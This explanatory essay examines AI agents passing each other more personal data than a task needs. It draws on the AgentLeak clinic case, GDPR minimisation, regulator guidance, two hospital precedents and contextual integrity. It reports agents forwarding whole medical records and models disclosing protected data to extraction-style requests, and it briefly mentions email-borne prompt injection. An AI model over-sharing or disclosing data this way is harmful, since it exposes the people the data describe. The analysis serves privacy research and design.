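# When AI agents share more data with each other than a task needs: violation, risk or breach

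## How AI agents pass data to one another, and three ways it can go wrong

Over-sharing between AI agents occurs when one agent passes another more data than the task requires, often personal data. Both agents often belong to the same system, so this can happen without any outsider seeing the data. Lawyers, privacy theorists and security engineers disagree about what to call it, partly because they use one word, usually "leak" or "breach", for different events.

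### Agents and delegation

The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data-protection authority, defines an AI agent as an artificial intelligence system that uses language models to meet a goal. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces more text. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of agent privacy, describes a loop in which the model works out what to do next, does it, looks at the result and repeats these steps until it has finished the task. The model acts through tools, which are other software it can use, such as a database, a calendar or an email account.

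The operator of a chatbot can protect sensitive data at a single point, by filtering the answer before the user sees it. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents have no such single point, because sensitive data pass through database queries, retrieved records and working notes long before there is an answer.

In many systems, a coordinating agent also splits a task into parts, delegates each part to a worker agent (often called a subagent) and assembles the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system that was asked to identify the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the search among subagents working in parallel, and the system found the answers. A single agent failed because it searched one company after another. The coordinator writes its instructions to subagents in ordinary language and selects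 what information to include. The user usually doesn't see these inter-agent messages.

Agents can also delegate work without the user asking them to. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviewing a large set of files and writing a one-page brief, using prompts that neither required nor prohibited subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and GLM-5.3 in 74, while Claude Opus 5 and the Codex and Gemini command-line agents never did. A user of one of these systems may not know how many agents will handle a request.

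### The clinic's message

In *AgentLeak*, a benchmark for privacy in multi-agent systems, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) report a case they found while auditing real healthcare workflows. A scheduling agent arranging a patient's appointment delegated part of the job to a verification agent and sent it the patient's complete medical record. The final confirmation leaked nothing, so any check of the final output would have passed it.

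The scheduling agent needed the patient's name and preferred times, but not a history of diagnoses or a social security number. El Yagoubi and colleagues call the fields a task requires the allowed set. They fix that set in advance and count anything else an agent passes on as too much. In the simplest version of the case, the clinic runs both agents and treats them as parts of one system, so they are trusted agents that can exchange data freely. Nobody outside the clinic reads the message.

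Even a person's preferred times can reveal private information. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for limiting what agents tell each other, discusses a similar scheduling task in which the coordinator needs only one feasible time. A conventional system may send the coordinator the person's whole pattern of availability. Deleting words such as "medical" does not always help, because the pattern can reveal why the person is unavailable. For instance, a patient who is never free on Monday, Wednesday or Friday mornings might be on dialysis, and a list of their free slots would hint at that.

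### Where the data travel

AgentLeak, by El Yagoubi and colleagues, distinguishes seven paths that data can take through a system of agents. The clinic entries below are illustrations.

| Path | What it carries | In a clinic's booking system |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The answer that the user sees | The appointment confirmation |
| Inter-agent messages | Instructions and background that agents send each other | The request to the verification agent |
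| Tool inputs | Data that an agent sends to other software | A query to an insurer's database |
| Tool outputs | Data that the software returns | The patient's insurance status |
| Shared memory | Notes that several agents can read and write | The patient's usual preferred times |
| Logs | The system's record of its own activity | A copy of each message and query |
| Files | Documents and records that agents save | An appointment letter |

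They class inter-agent messages and shared memory as internal, and the other five paths as external because they cross the system's boundary, where established security products can inspect them. The agent frameworks they examined had no comparable protection for the two internal paths, and their tests found over-sharing more often on those paths than in final outputs.

Some of the external paths are hardly more visible to the user. The AEPD describes calls to tools and internet services as "partial outputs", which carry personal data out of the system but are neither aimed at the user nor the end result. The user and even the responsible organisation may therefore fail to notice them. A single request may trigger between 5 and 20 such calls, according to *ToolMinimize* (2026), which proposes a filter for them.

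Memory and logs matter because they retain data. Short-term memory holds what an agent has done during the current run, and long-term memory carries information into later sessions. An organisation can partition memory by purpose, case and user. If it instead keeps everything in one store and lets agents select what they use, an agent booking an appointment for one patient may be able to access another patient's details. Logs form what the AEPD calls a "shadow memory". If several business processes use the same language model, its logs can collect the prompts from all of them. Data can also move from one path to another. Once the scheduling agent has put the medical record into a message, the system may copy that message into a log, and the verification agent may save a summary of it to shared memory.

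Such a movement may or may not cross a trust boundary, which is the line past which data reach someone who is not authorised to have them or who answers to a different principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for). *ToolMinimize* treats the step from user to agent as trusted, because the user chose to take it. The step from agent to tool is semi-trusted, because a separate company with its own data policies may operate the tool. Trust between agents varies, because the user consented only to the first agent's practices.

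### Why agents forward everything

An agent's context is all the text its model has to work with: the instructions, the conversation so far, the documents it has opened and the results of its tool calls. When an agent delegates a task, it could send only a few fields from that context, but it often sends the whole context. The builders of these systems have given sensible reasons for preferring this.

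The main one is reliability. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, an essay from the AI company Cognition, Yan (2025) imagines a system asked to copy the video game Flappy Bird. One subagent misreads its part and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while another makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Yan argues that giving both subagents the original request would not be enough, because any detail of the earlier conversation might affect how a subtask should be read. He therefore recommends sharing "full agent traces, not just individual messages". Anthropic met the problem in practice. When its lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic responded by making the task descriptions more detailed.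 By 2026 Cognition was deploying multi-agent systems of its own, and in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still recommended that a weaker model consulting a stronger one share a copy of its full context, as a reasonable shortcut.

This reasoning comes largely from programming and is not about personal data. An extra file in the context there may waste money or distract the model, but it seldom reveals medical information. In a clinic, the same habit of sharing extra context would send a patient's diagnosis along with the appointment details.

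An agent may also receive more data than it needs because full sharing is the default, or because it is faster and cheaper. According to *Handoffs*, a page in the documentation for OpenAI's agent-building software, an agent that takes over a conversation from another "gets to see the entire previous conversation history" unless the developer adds a filter. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026), from LangChain, another maker of such software, describes "forked" subagents, which inherit the supervisor's full conversation. Forking can be faster and cheaper than a fresh start because the subagent doesn't have to reopen files the supervisor has already read, and the system can reuse computation it has already done on the same text. Selecting which fields to share also takes extra work.

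The models themselves may contribute to oversharing. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested four models with the same confidential records and privacy policy, changing only the description of the recipient and the format of the reply. In plain text, the models disclosed protected data in 83.3 per cent of cases when the recipient was described as a human user and 94.8 per cent when it was described as an AI agent. Both figures are high because many of the requests were designed to extract the data; with ordinary requests the rate was 12 per cent. The gap between human and agent recipients almost disappeared when the models had to reply in JSON, a format software commonly uses to exchange data. In a follow-up, GPT-4o also disclosed more to a human engineer than to an ordinary user, and the difference between engineer and agent was too small to establish.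 A similar check on Llama 3.3 did not confirm the effect. All four models are now old. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that some models have been less careful with recipients that seem technical. Software defaults probably better explain why agents pass whole records to one another.

Those defaults differ, however. LangChain's standard subagent is "isolated" and receives only the supervisor's task description. In Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, an ordinary subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary. Agents sometimes work better with less context. Yan reports that Cognition's code reviewer performs best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, and Bengre and Curme recommend isolation for verifiers because the supervisor's reasoning can bias them. The clinic's second agent was also a verifier, so there was less engineering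 reason than usual to send it everything. Isolation doesn't guarantee privacy, though, because the supervisor still writes the task description and can include a diagnosis in it.

### Violation, risk and breach

El Yagoubi and colleagues ask in AgentLeak whether over-sharing between trusted agents is always a privacy violation. In section VII.A, they answer by distinguishing three levels.

They call the first a *policy violation*. An agent shares more than the task strictly requires, which violates data minimisation, the principle that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. They find this principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Quebec's Law 25. By their definition, the clinic's message is a violation as soon as the scheduling agent sends it, even if no outsider ever sees the record. "Minimisation violation" is a more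 exact name, since minimisation is the policy the agent broke.

At the second level, *risk amplification*, over-sharing has increased the likelihood or severity of a later leak, but nothing has yet left the trusted setting. The record is now in a message, and perhaps in shared memory, where a compromised agent could extract it, a log could capture it by accident, or the system could keep it longer than anyone intended.

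An *actual confidentiality breach*, the third level, happens when sensitive data reach an unauthorised party. El Yagoubi and colleagues mention an external attacker, an unintended third-party service, and a user who should not have access. In the clinic, a breach would occur if an intruder opened the log and read the record.

One event can belong to more than one level. The clinic's message is a minimisation violation and also adds risk, but a breach requires something further to happen. A breach can also occur without over-sharing. If an intruder intercepts a message containing only the patient's name and preferred times, the intruder has obtained confidential data even though the scheduling agent sent nothing unnecessary. The benchmark by El Yagoubi and colleagues mainly measures the first level, along with the conditions that make the second possible, and they do not claim that every case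 of internal over-sharing is a breach.

Their vocabulary is less careful. They gloss the first level as a "data minimization breach", which gives it the very word that they need for the third. Section III.C of the same paper also contains a second scheme, with different names and different lines between them:

- *Internal exposure*: an agent processes data internally, which is necessary for the work but creates risk.
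- *Effective leakage*: data cross a trust boundary without authorisation, for example into a log or an external tool.
- *Real harm*: an unauthorised party actually exploits the data or gains access to them.

The clinic's message is hard to classify. If both agents are inside one trust boundary, the message looks like internal exposure, the mildest category. But the benchmark's formula counts a leak whenever a field outside the allowed set appears on any of the seven paths, so the message counts as leakage. A separate table of definitions treats all the protected data as unauthorised for internal sharing. Read literally, that would make sharing even the patient's name a leak, although the allowed set permits it. A leakage rate reported in a study of this kind may therefore refer to over-sharing alone, with no outsider involved.

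There are four views on what, if anything, was wrong with the clinic's message. On a strict reading of data-protection law, sharing personal data unnecessarily is a violation in itself, whoever receives the data. Under contextual integrity, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, the answer depends on whether the flow of information fits the norms of its setting, here medical care. On the security view, over-sharing matters to the extent that it makes a later leak more likely or more severe. On the narrowest view, the message was wrong only if someone disclosed or accessed the data without authority or by accident.

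## The view that unnecessary sharing is a violation in itself

On a strict reading of data-protection law, the clinic broke the law when its scheduling agent sent the patient's whole medical record to the verification agent, and would have done so even if both agents had deleted the record a second later. This view rests on the wording of a few articles of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU and has since amended it, but the minimisation principle in the UK version is still word for word the one the EU adopted.

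### From the wording to a violation

The regulation's duties apply to the processing of personal data, so the argument must first show that a message between two programs counts as processing. The patient's diagnoses and social security number are personal data because they relate to an identifiable person. Article 4(2) defines processing as "any operation or set of operations" on such data, automated or not, and its examples include retrieval, storage, use and "disclosure by transmission". The scheduling agent retrieved the record and used it to write a message, which the system then transmitted and probably stored a copy of.

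The clinic is processing personal data when one of its agents shares a record with another, even though both agents are its own. The sharing may not count as disclosure, because Article 4(9) requires a recipient to be a person or body, and software is neither. But disclosure is only one of the examples of processing in Article 4(2). A hospital computer that retrieves a record and stores a second copy is processing personal data even though nobody receives anything.

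The clinic can't blame the agent either. The regulation places its duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, and a controller has to be a person or an organisation. The AEPD classes agents as "means" of processing, like any other system an organisation chooses to use. It suggests that organisations start their analysis by imagining people in the agents' place. Suppose an agent notices a business trip in an employee's diary and books the trains and the hotel. An office assistant or a travel agency could have done the same work with the same data, and the AEPD says the analysis of purpose and minimisation is the same in all three cases. In the clinic, the equivalent would be a receptionist who hands over the patient's entire file when asking a colleague to confirm a booking. A manager could reasonably call that a fault without checking whether the colleague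 had read the file.

Article 5 applies once the message counts as the clinic's own processing. Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 5(1)(c), the minimisation principle, limits the data to "what is necessary" for those purposes. If the purpose of the message was to confirm an appointment, the history of diagnoses fails that test. Neither provision refers to who saw the data or whether anyone was harmed.

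The structure of Article 5(1) supports this reading. Point (f) separately requires appropriate security, including protection against unauthorised processing, and Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach. If surplus data were unlawful only when an unauthorised person obtained them, point (c) would add very little to point (f). The legislators probably meant point (c) to impose a requirement of its own.

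Article 5(2) then puts the burden of proof on the controller, which must "be able to demonstrate compliance" with all these principles. This is awkward when agents compose their messages to each other in ordinary language as they go. A clinic can't show what its agents shared unless it records their messages, but recording everything creates another store of medical data. As a compromise, the AEPD recommends that a component serving several business processes, such as the language model, log only the origin and type of each request. The content would go into a separate log for each process, under the controller's own policies.

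Article 25 extends the duty to the design of the system. Its first paragraph requires a controller to take measures that put principles such as minimisation into effect, both when it chooses its means of processing and during the processing itself. The controller may take into account the cost, the state of the art and the risk to the people concerned. The second paragraph requires it to ensure that "by default" it processes only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This requirement covers the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the accessibility of the data. A clinic could therefore fail to meet it by making records too accessible inside its own systems, even if it holds only the records it should.

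The words "by default" matter because some agent-building software, such as OpenAI's, passes on the whole conversation by default. A clinic that kept this setting in a system handling patient data would be doing nearly the opposite of what Article 25(2) requires, and the clinic, not the software's maker, would be responsible under the article. But Article 25 is a duty to take appropriate measures, so a clinic whose well-designed filter failed once might still have complied with it, even though the message that got through contained data that Article 5(1)(c) did not allow.

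### What regulators have said about agents

The AEPD comes closest to applying this reading to agents. When agents divide up a task that involves personal data, it wants the controller to ensure that all the subtasks are "necessary, only necessary, and in the appropriate order". It also expects an agent's designers to minimise and isolate personal data at every step, from taking in information to acting. In one of its examples, an agent has to check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the list, which would mean processing every other guest's data, or it could ask the organiser whether that employee is on it. The AEPD warns against agents that try to be effective by "brute force" on the volume of data.

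In the passage most useful for the clinic's case, the AEPD says that minimisation applies both to the processing as a whole and to each operation within it, which it calls the granularity of minimisation. In a system that answers emails automatically, the operation that checks a reply's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name. The operation that sends the reply needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text. The organisation is entitled to have both pieces of information, but each operation should receive only the piece it needs. The AEPD compares this to the "need-to-know" rule for classified documents. If the two operations were separate agents, the rule would limit what one could pass to the other.

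The AEPD takes the same approach to memory. If an organisation does not partition its agents' memory, data about a person from one process can end up in the reasoning or actions of another, and the AEPD considers this excessive processing. It also suggests letting a controller switch off persistent memory for particular high-risk subtasks, so that irrelevant personal data are not carried into later work.

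The AEPD divides threats into those that come from authorised processing and those that come from unauthorised processing. Unauthorised processing includes cases where attackers hide instructions in an email for the agent to obey, or gain illicit access to an agent's memory. Excessive retention, undivided memory and poor control of an agent's reasoning are threats from authorised processing, and involve no intruder. The AEPD lists failure to minimise and personal data breaches as separate possible results of poorly controlled reasoning. In a footnote, it also distinguishes effects that are certain from those that are only risks. Recording all of a person's communications is certain to affect that person's rights, whatever happens later. If the recording has no legitimate basis, the AEPD already considers it a regulatory breach, and a leak would be an additional effect. The clinic case is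 fairly similar, although the AEPD's example involves far more intrusive processing than one unnecessary message.

The AEPD did not set out to judge any specific system in its guidance, and it mostly describes what "could" violate the minimisation principle. It never declares a message between two trusted agents unlawful. Its recommendation to filter the data that pass between an agent's steps mainly concerns steps that send data to third parties.

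The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar but more general view in *Data protection and privacy risks*, the main chapter of a January 2026 report on agents. It says organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future" and need a justifiable reason for the agent both to access the information and to use it. The ICO compares this to the principle of least privilege, under which each user of a computer system gets only the permissions their work requires. It also says that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, however autonomous the agents are, because agents are not legal entities. The ICO lists processing "beyond what is necessary" as a new risk, separate from threats to cyber security.

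The companies and experts the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should have at first. Some wanted users to open up access gradually, as a system proved reliable. Others preferred to give an agent a wide range of information from the start, because context helps it perform better. The ICO was also worried about agents communicating in ways people can't see, but mainly because this makes it harder to know where and how a system is processing data. *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, points out that the ICO explicitly did not intend the report as guidance. The report is evidence of how the regulator is thinking, but a company could not rely on it as a ruling.

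Ireland's Data Protection Commission is an important regulator because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in the country. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes its supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025. The glossary defines processing as "doing something with the personal data", which includes sharing the data or making them available. The Commission describes a voluntary system in which it tries to influence the design of products before they process anyone's data. This fits Article 25, under which the duty begins before any harm could have occurred.

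The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, has limited relevance here because it is confined to training. Several companies had planned to train their models on private messages obtained through agents, and the Commission secured commitments that they would not. It called such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. It also warned that connecting agents to health data and other specially protected data creates significant risks. The Commission objected to what companies planned to do internally with data they would already hold, without alleging a leak. It is still assessing other issues with agents, and the statement does not show how it would view one agent sending another too much data.

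### Liability without a proven leak

The best-known precedent for penalising an organisation without proof of a leak is the European Court of Human Rights case *I v. Finland* (2008). It is older than the GDPR and does not come from data-protection law. The applicant was a nurse who had learned in 1987 that she was HIV-positive. From 1989 to 1994 she worked on fixed-term contracts at a public hospital where she was also a patient at the infectious diseases clinic. According to a legal database's summary of the case, all the hospital's staff could open the patient register, which included diagnoses. In 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues had looked her up.

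The nurse could not prove who had looked at her record, though SCL's *Data Security and Human Rights* (2008), a note from a British technology-law society, reports some indication that colleagues had seen it. In comments that appeared in *ECHR medical privacy landmark ruling* (2008), the security engineer Ross Anderson blamed the hospital's access controls, which could not keep colleagues out of the record, and its audit trail, which could not show which of them had opened it. Even without that proof, the Court found that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Laws that would let her sue afterwards were not enough, because the state had to provide "practical and effective protection" that excluded unauthorised access in the first place. Digital Health's *European Court fines Finland for data breach* puts the award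 at about €14,000 in damages and €20,000 in costs.

The judgment therefore shows that liability does not depend on proof of a leak. It also shows that members of an organisation are not automatically authorised to see everything it holds, because the nurse's colleagues were hospital staff with working access to the register. But the Court was enforcing a duty to protect medical records from unauthorised people, and it did not hold that giving someone more data than they need is a violation in itself. The case also involved more than unnecessary access, since word of the diagnosis had apparently spread and the nurse had lost her contract.

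A Portuguese case came closer to the minimisation principle. On 17 July 2018, Portugal's data-protection authority fined the Barreiro-Montijo hospital €400,000 under the GDPR. The authority did not publish its decision, but Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement* summarises press reports of the investigation. The reports said the hospital had 985 registered doctor profiles but only 296 doctors. Psychologists, dietitians and other staff had access to patient data through false profiles, and doctors of any specialty could open every patient's file.

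Accounts of the legal basis differ. The lawyer Bairrão, in *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in Portugal*, lists two infringements and describes the first as a failure of integrity and confidentiality, the security principle in Article 5(1)(f). The software company AuraQuantic, in *First substantial GDPR fine issued against a hospital in Portugal*, lists three: €150,000 for violating the minimisation principle by allowing indiscriminate access, €150,000 for violating integrity and confidentiality, and €100,000 for failing to guarantee the continuing security of the hospital's systems. If AuraQuantic is right, the authority treated excessive internal access as a minimisation violation and fined the hospital separately for it. If the authority used only the security principle, the case supports the strict view much less. A lawyer's account would normally deserve more weight than a software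 company's blog, though AuraQuantic's three figures do add up to the total fine.

According to all of these accounts, the authority fined the hospital for the access its staff had. None of them reports that the fine depended on a particular patient's data reaching an outsider. The hospital had appealed by late November 2018, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *400 000 euros d'amende pour un hôpital portugais* (2018). The fine is evidence of how one regulator read the law in the GDPR's first months, but it has less weight than a court's judgment would.

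Both precedents also differ from the clinic because the people who could open the records in Finland and Portugal were human. A colleague who reads a diagnosis may remember it, repeat it or treat the patient differently, as the nurse feared. The verification agent will not gossip about the patient. Defenders of the strict view can reply that Article 4(2) explicitly covers automated operations and that Article 5(1)(c) makes no exception for software. That is a good reply, but it relies on the text of the regulation, and the hospital cases add little support.

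### The case for a stricter rule

Law professor Brett Frischmann and security technologist Bruce Schneier think existing law requires too little of AI agents. In *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents* (2026), they propose that governments require AI companies, by default, to collect and use only the data strictly necessary for a task that the user has specified and authorised. Companies could depart from this default only with consent that they could show to be informed, and a few clicks on a privacy notice would not count. Their main concern is the commercial use of consumers' data. They expect companies to use personal agents as they have used social media, to gather as much data as possible for advertising, personalised prices and training.

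They think agents make this problem worse because agents work unsupervised, persist from one task to the next and delegate work to other agents across organisational boundaries, where they are harder to monitor. They don't expect the market to solve it. Large buyers such as hospitals, banks and law firms can negotiate limits on what an agent collects and shares, they say, while consumers have to hand over everything and accept blanket terms. They use the comparison to argue that strict limits are practical.

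Two of Frischmann and Schneier's arguments for minimisation apply even when no company is exploiting anyone. The first is that fewer copies of data leave less to steal, but this depends on the risk of a later leak. The second, that minimisation controls what agents do as well as what they know, supports the strict view more directly. If a user has to name a task and authorise the data for it, the agent has less freedom to look for other things to do. Frischmann and Schneier accept that this adds friction, but consider it useful. On this argument, sending an agent surplus data already means losing control over it. This is plausible, but their essay is advocacy and includes no test of whether agents with less data stay closer to their instructions.

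They also measure necessity against a task that the user specifies, whereas Article 5 of the GDPR measures it against a purpose that the controller specifies. Under their rule, the patient's request for an appointment would set the limit, however the clinic described its purposes. They are more lenient than the GDPR on consent. Consent can be a lawful basis for processing under Article 6, but Article 5(1)(c) contains no exception for it, so a patient's agreement would not make an irrelevant diagnosis necessary for a booking.

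### How far the view reaches

The strict view applies only to living people's personal data, because that is all the GDPR protects. If a company's agents share more of its source code or merger plans with each other than a task requires, that may be careless, but it isn't a minimisation violation unless the files also contain information about identifiable people. The regulation also exempts individuals' purely personal or household activities. A person whose own agents share her medical history with each other to plan a holiday doesn't violate it, although a company that provides the agents may still have duties.

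A bigger difficulty is that whether sharing is unnecessary depends on how the controller describes the purpose. If the clinic defines the verification agent's purpose as confirming that a time is free, the agent needs almost nothing from the medical record. If the purpose is to check that the patient is eligible for the appointment, the agent may need a referral, the insurance details and perhaps the social security number. If the purpose is "coordinating the patient's care", the clinic can argue that most of the record is necessary. The agent may send the same message under all three descriptions.

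The law puts some limits on how broadly a purpose can be defined. Article 5(1)(b) requires purposes to be specified and explicit, and Article 25(2) refers to "each specific purpose", which is hard to reconcile with a single purpose that covers everything an agent might do. The ICO identifies broad purposes as a particular risk with agents, because developers want them to handle open-ended tasks. It suggests that organisations specify a purpose for each stage of processing. Recent changes in the UK gave controllers more certainty about which purposes they may pursue, but did not change the limit on data for each purpose. Since February 2026, the UK GDPR has contained a separate article on when a new purpose counts as compatible with the original one, including a list of cases that automatically qualify. It also now gives transfers within a group of companies for internal administration as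 an example of a possible legitimate interest. But the example covers only necessary transfers, and a compatible purpose is not enough by itself to make processing lawful.

None of this defines exactly how specific a controller's purpose has to be, and two honest lawyers could describe the clinic's purpose differently. A minimisation violation is therefore easiest to establish when the data would be unnecessary under any reasonable description of the purpose, such as a decades-old diagnosis that has no bearing on the appointment. Whether data such as the social security number is necessary depends on what the verification agent was supposed to verify.

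Someone could also accept the clinic's narrow purpose and still deny that the message was a violation. Article 4(2) defines processing as an operation "or set of operations", so the clinic could argue that the entire booking was one act of processing and should be judged as a whole. This argument fails if no part of the booking required the diagnosis, because the record was then unnecessary on either approach. But if the scheduling agent needed the diagnosis to choose the right specialist, the clinic was entitled to use it for the booking. The verification agent then received it as part of the same booking, for the same purpose and under the same controller, so the clinic processed no unnecessary data when the booking is judged as a whole.

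The AEPD's email example is the best answer to this, because the organisation in it also needs both the name and the text, yet the AEPD still wants to keep each from the operation that has no use for it. Article 25(2) also helps, since it limits the extent of processing and the accessibility of data as well as the amount. The answer seems right as a guide to building systems, but it is less secure as a statement of what is already unlawful, because it comes from one national authority's guidance and neither hospital case tested it. The strict view is well supported when a message contains data that the controller's purpose never required. When the data were necessary for one agent's part of the work but not for another's, the regulation can support a finding of violation, though a court could reasonably decline to make one.

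## The view that it depends on the norms of the setting

Suppose receptionists at the clinic have always opened a patient's whole file in confidence to arrange an appointment, and patients know and accept this. If a scheduling agent now sends the whole file to a verification agent for the same task, it shares more than the task needs, so the clinic has violated the GDPR's minimisation principle on the strict reading. But under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the clinic may have done nothing wrong, because the norms of a setting do not always limit the information shared to what the task needs.

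### The five parameters

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed, as a way to deal with surveillance in public, that every flow of personal information has to suit its context. A theory that protects only secrets can't easily explain why a data broker shouldn't record what is in a customer's basket, since anyone in the shop can see it. Under Nissenbaum's theory, norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a given setting, and norms of distribution govern who may pass it on to whom. As an example of appropriateness, Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, says he would share details of his physical condition in a medical setting, but not his salary.

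Nissenbaum (2009) set out the full theory in *Privacy in Context*. She argued that people who complain about privacy mostly accept that information has to be shared, and object only when someone shares it improperly. In extracts posted by Internet2, a network organisation for American universities, she describes an informational norm in terms of the parameters below.

| Parameter | Meaning | In the clinic's message |
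|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes the information on, and in what role | The scheduling agent, doing a receptionist's work |
| Recipient | Who gets it, and in what role | The verification agent, doing a booking clerk's work |
| Data subject | Whom the information is about | The patient |
| Information type | What kind of information it is | A complete medical record |
| Transmission principle | The condition on which it moves | None stated |

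Confidentiality and consent are common transmission principles. Nissenbaum (2019) says in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that a description that omits any parameter is ambiguous. She cites two large survey studies she ran with Kirsten Martin as evidence that people interpret incomplete descriptions in different ways.

Judging the clinic's message also requires norms to compare it with. Suppose that booking staff at this clinic may open a patient's whole file, but only in confidence and for the current appointment. Billing staff may see treatment codes and insurance details, and the doctors treating the patient may see everything. The message would then violate the norms, because it was sent without conditions, so the verification agent was free to keep the record or use it for something else.

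If the condition becomes "for this booking only", the message conforms, even though the verification agent still receives the same data, including the irrelevant diagnoses. If the condition stays the same but the recipient is a billing agent, the message is a violation again, because billing staff at this clinic may not see diagnoses, however briefly they hold them. If the recipient is an agent preparing notes for the patient's specialist, the message is acceptable. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, part of a textbook on social research, similarly notes that many people would be happy for their doctor to send their records to another doctor, but not to sell them to a marketing company.

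The condition "for this booking only" restricts what the verification agent does with the record after receiving it, and a theory about flows may not cover this. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add use as a parameter. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded", partly because a company can get data by buying the firm that holds them, even where the law restricts transfers between the two. An agent that saves a medical record and consults it a month later for an unrelated job raises the same problem, since the data have not moved to anyone new.

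### How to judge a new practice

The clinic's norms were made for people, so a message between two agents may count as a new practice. The extracts on Internet2 include a nine-step procedure for such cases. The evaluator describes the flow, identifies the context and the parameters, and looks for departures from entrenched norms. Any departure is a prima facie violation, and Nissenbaum admits that this makes the theory "inherently conservative" up to this stage of the procedure. But someone can still defend the practice by showing it is morally better than what it replaces.

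Nissenbaum divides that evaluation into three layers: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness, and the purposes of the context itself. The third layer makes the theory distinctive. Medicine, for example, exists to cure disease, relieve pain and prevent contagion. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid seeing one, so a flow that frightens them undermines those purposes. The same test can justify a flow that the patient objects to. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors must report certain diseases to public-health officials, because reporting serves the aims of health care.

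To defend sending whole records between its agents, the clinic would therefore have to show that doing so helps patients' care more than any loss of trust harms it. Showing that bookings are faster wouldn't be enough. Whether patients would lose trust over a message that no person reads is an empirical question that the theory can't settle.

### Necessary and appropriate

Whether a task needs some data and whether the data may properly flow are separate questions, so there are four possible cases.

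| | The flow is appropriate | The flow is inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs the data | The verification agent receives the patient's name and preferred times | The clinic's marketing agent receives diagnoses in order to choose which patients will get a drug advertisement |
| The task does not need the data | A family doctor's agent refers a patient with a sprained wrist and includes the full history, as doctors there customarily do | The verification agent receives the patient's salary |

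Everything in the bottom row violates data minimisation, and everything in the right-hand column violates contextual integrity. The drug advertisement and the wrist referral each violate only one of the two. The marketing agent needs the diagnoses to do its job, so any allowed set based only on its task would include them. But patients told the clinic about their illnesses to get treatment, and using the diagnoses for advertising breaks the norm under which they shared that information.

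The GDPR also restricts the marketing agent, but through its rule on purposes, not through minimisation. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) say in *Regulating AI Agents* that the GDPR's core duties together require organisations to use data in ways that fit the original context and people's reasonable expectations. But they treat harm from sharing data out of context as separate from harm caused by a failure to build in minimisation. The GDPR as a whole is closer to Nissenbaum's theory than its minimisation principle is.

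Nissenbaum rejects the idea that the theory restates minimisation. She writes that there is "no presumption in favor of hoarding, holding, or stopping flow", and she lists data minimisation among the ideas that other theories wrongly equate with privacy. In her theory, need is one possible transmission principle, alongside others such as entitlement and compulsion. If a hospital's norm is that staff see only what they need to know, over-sharing violates that norm as well as the minimisation principle. Medical settings often have such norms, so the two approaches often agree about medical records, though for different reasons.

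*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested how AI models handle tasks that need data that should not be shared. For each of 1,026 images, a language model wrote two stories, one in which sharing the image was appropriate and one in which it wasn't. The agent's task required the image in both stories, so models could not find the right answer by checking whether the image was needed. Models did well when they saw only a list of the five parameters, but most did worse with the full stories. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96 to 84 per cent, mainly because it rejected appropriate sharing. InternVL3.5-14B fell from 97 to 90 per cent and made the opposite mistake more often, approving inappropriate sharing.

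The stories were also longer and more complicated than the lists, which may explain part of the drop. A language model classified the scenarios as appropriate or not, although human reviewers of 50 stories mostly agreed with the automated checks. Still, the benchmark shows that a designer can vary appropriateness while holding necessity fixed, so the two are different.

### Norms for agents that have none

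One objection is that nobody has settled what agents may tell each other. Scheduling agents have had only a few years to develop the kind of customs that receptionists developed over generations for handling patients' files. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts held in Valencia in March. It raises the possibility that researchers will have to revise, supplement or even discard contextual integrity, because agents do not work in a space with well-defined norms.

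One reply is to borrow the norms of the people whose work the agents do, as in the clinic example above. This works for a booking desk, but less well for a general assistant that does the work of a secretary, an accountant and a travel agent, because no human job combines their norms. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a user with separate agents for scheduling, financial planning and web browsing. Each agent may use information appropriately, but a company that operates all three could combine their information inappropriately.

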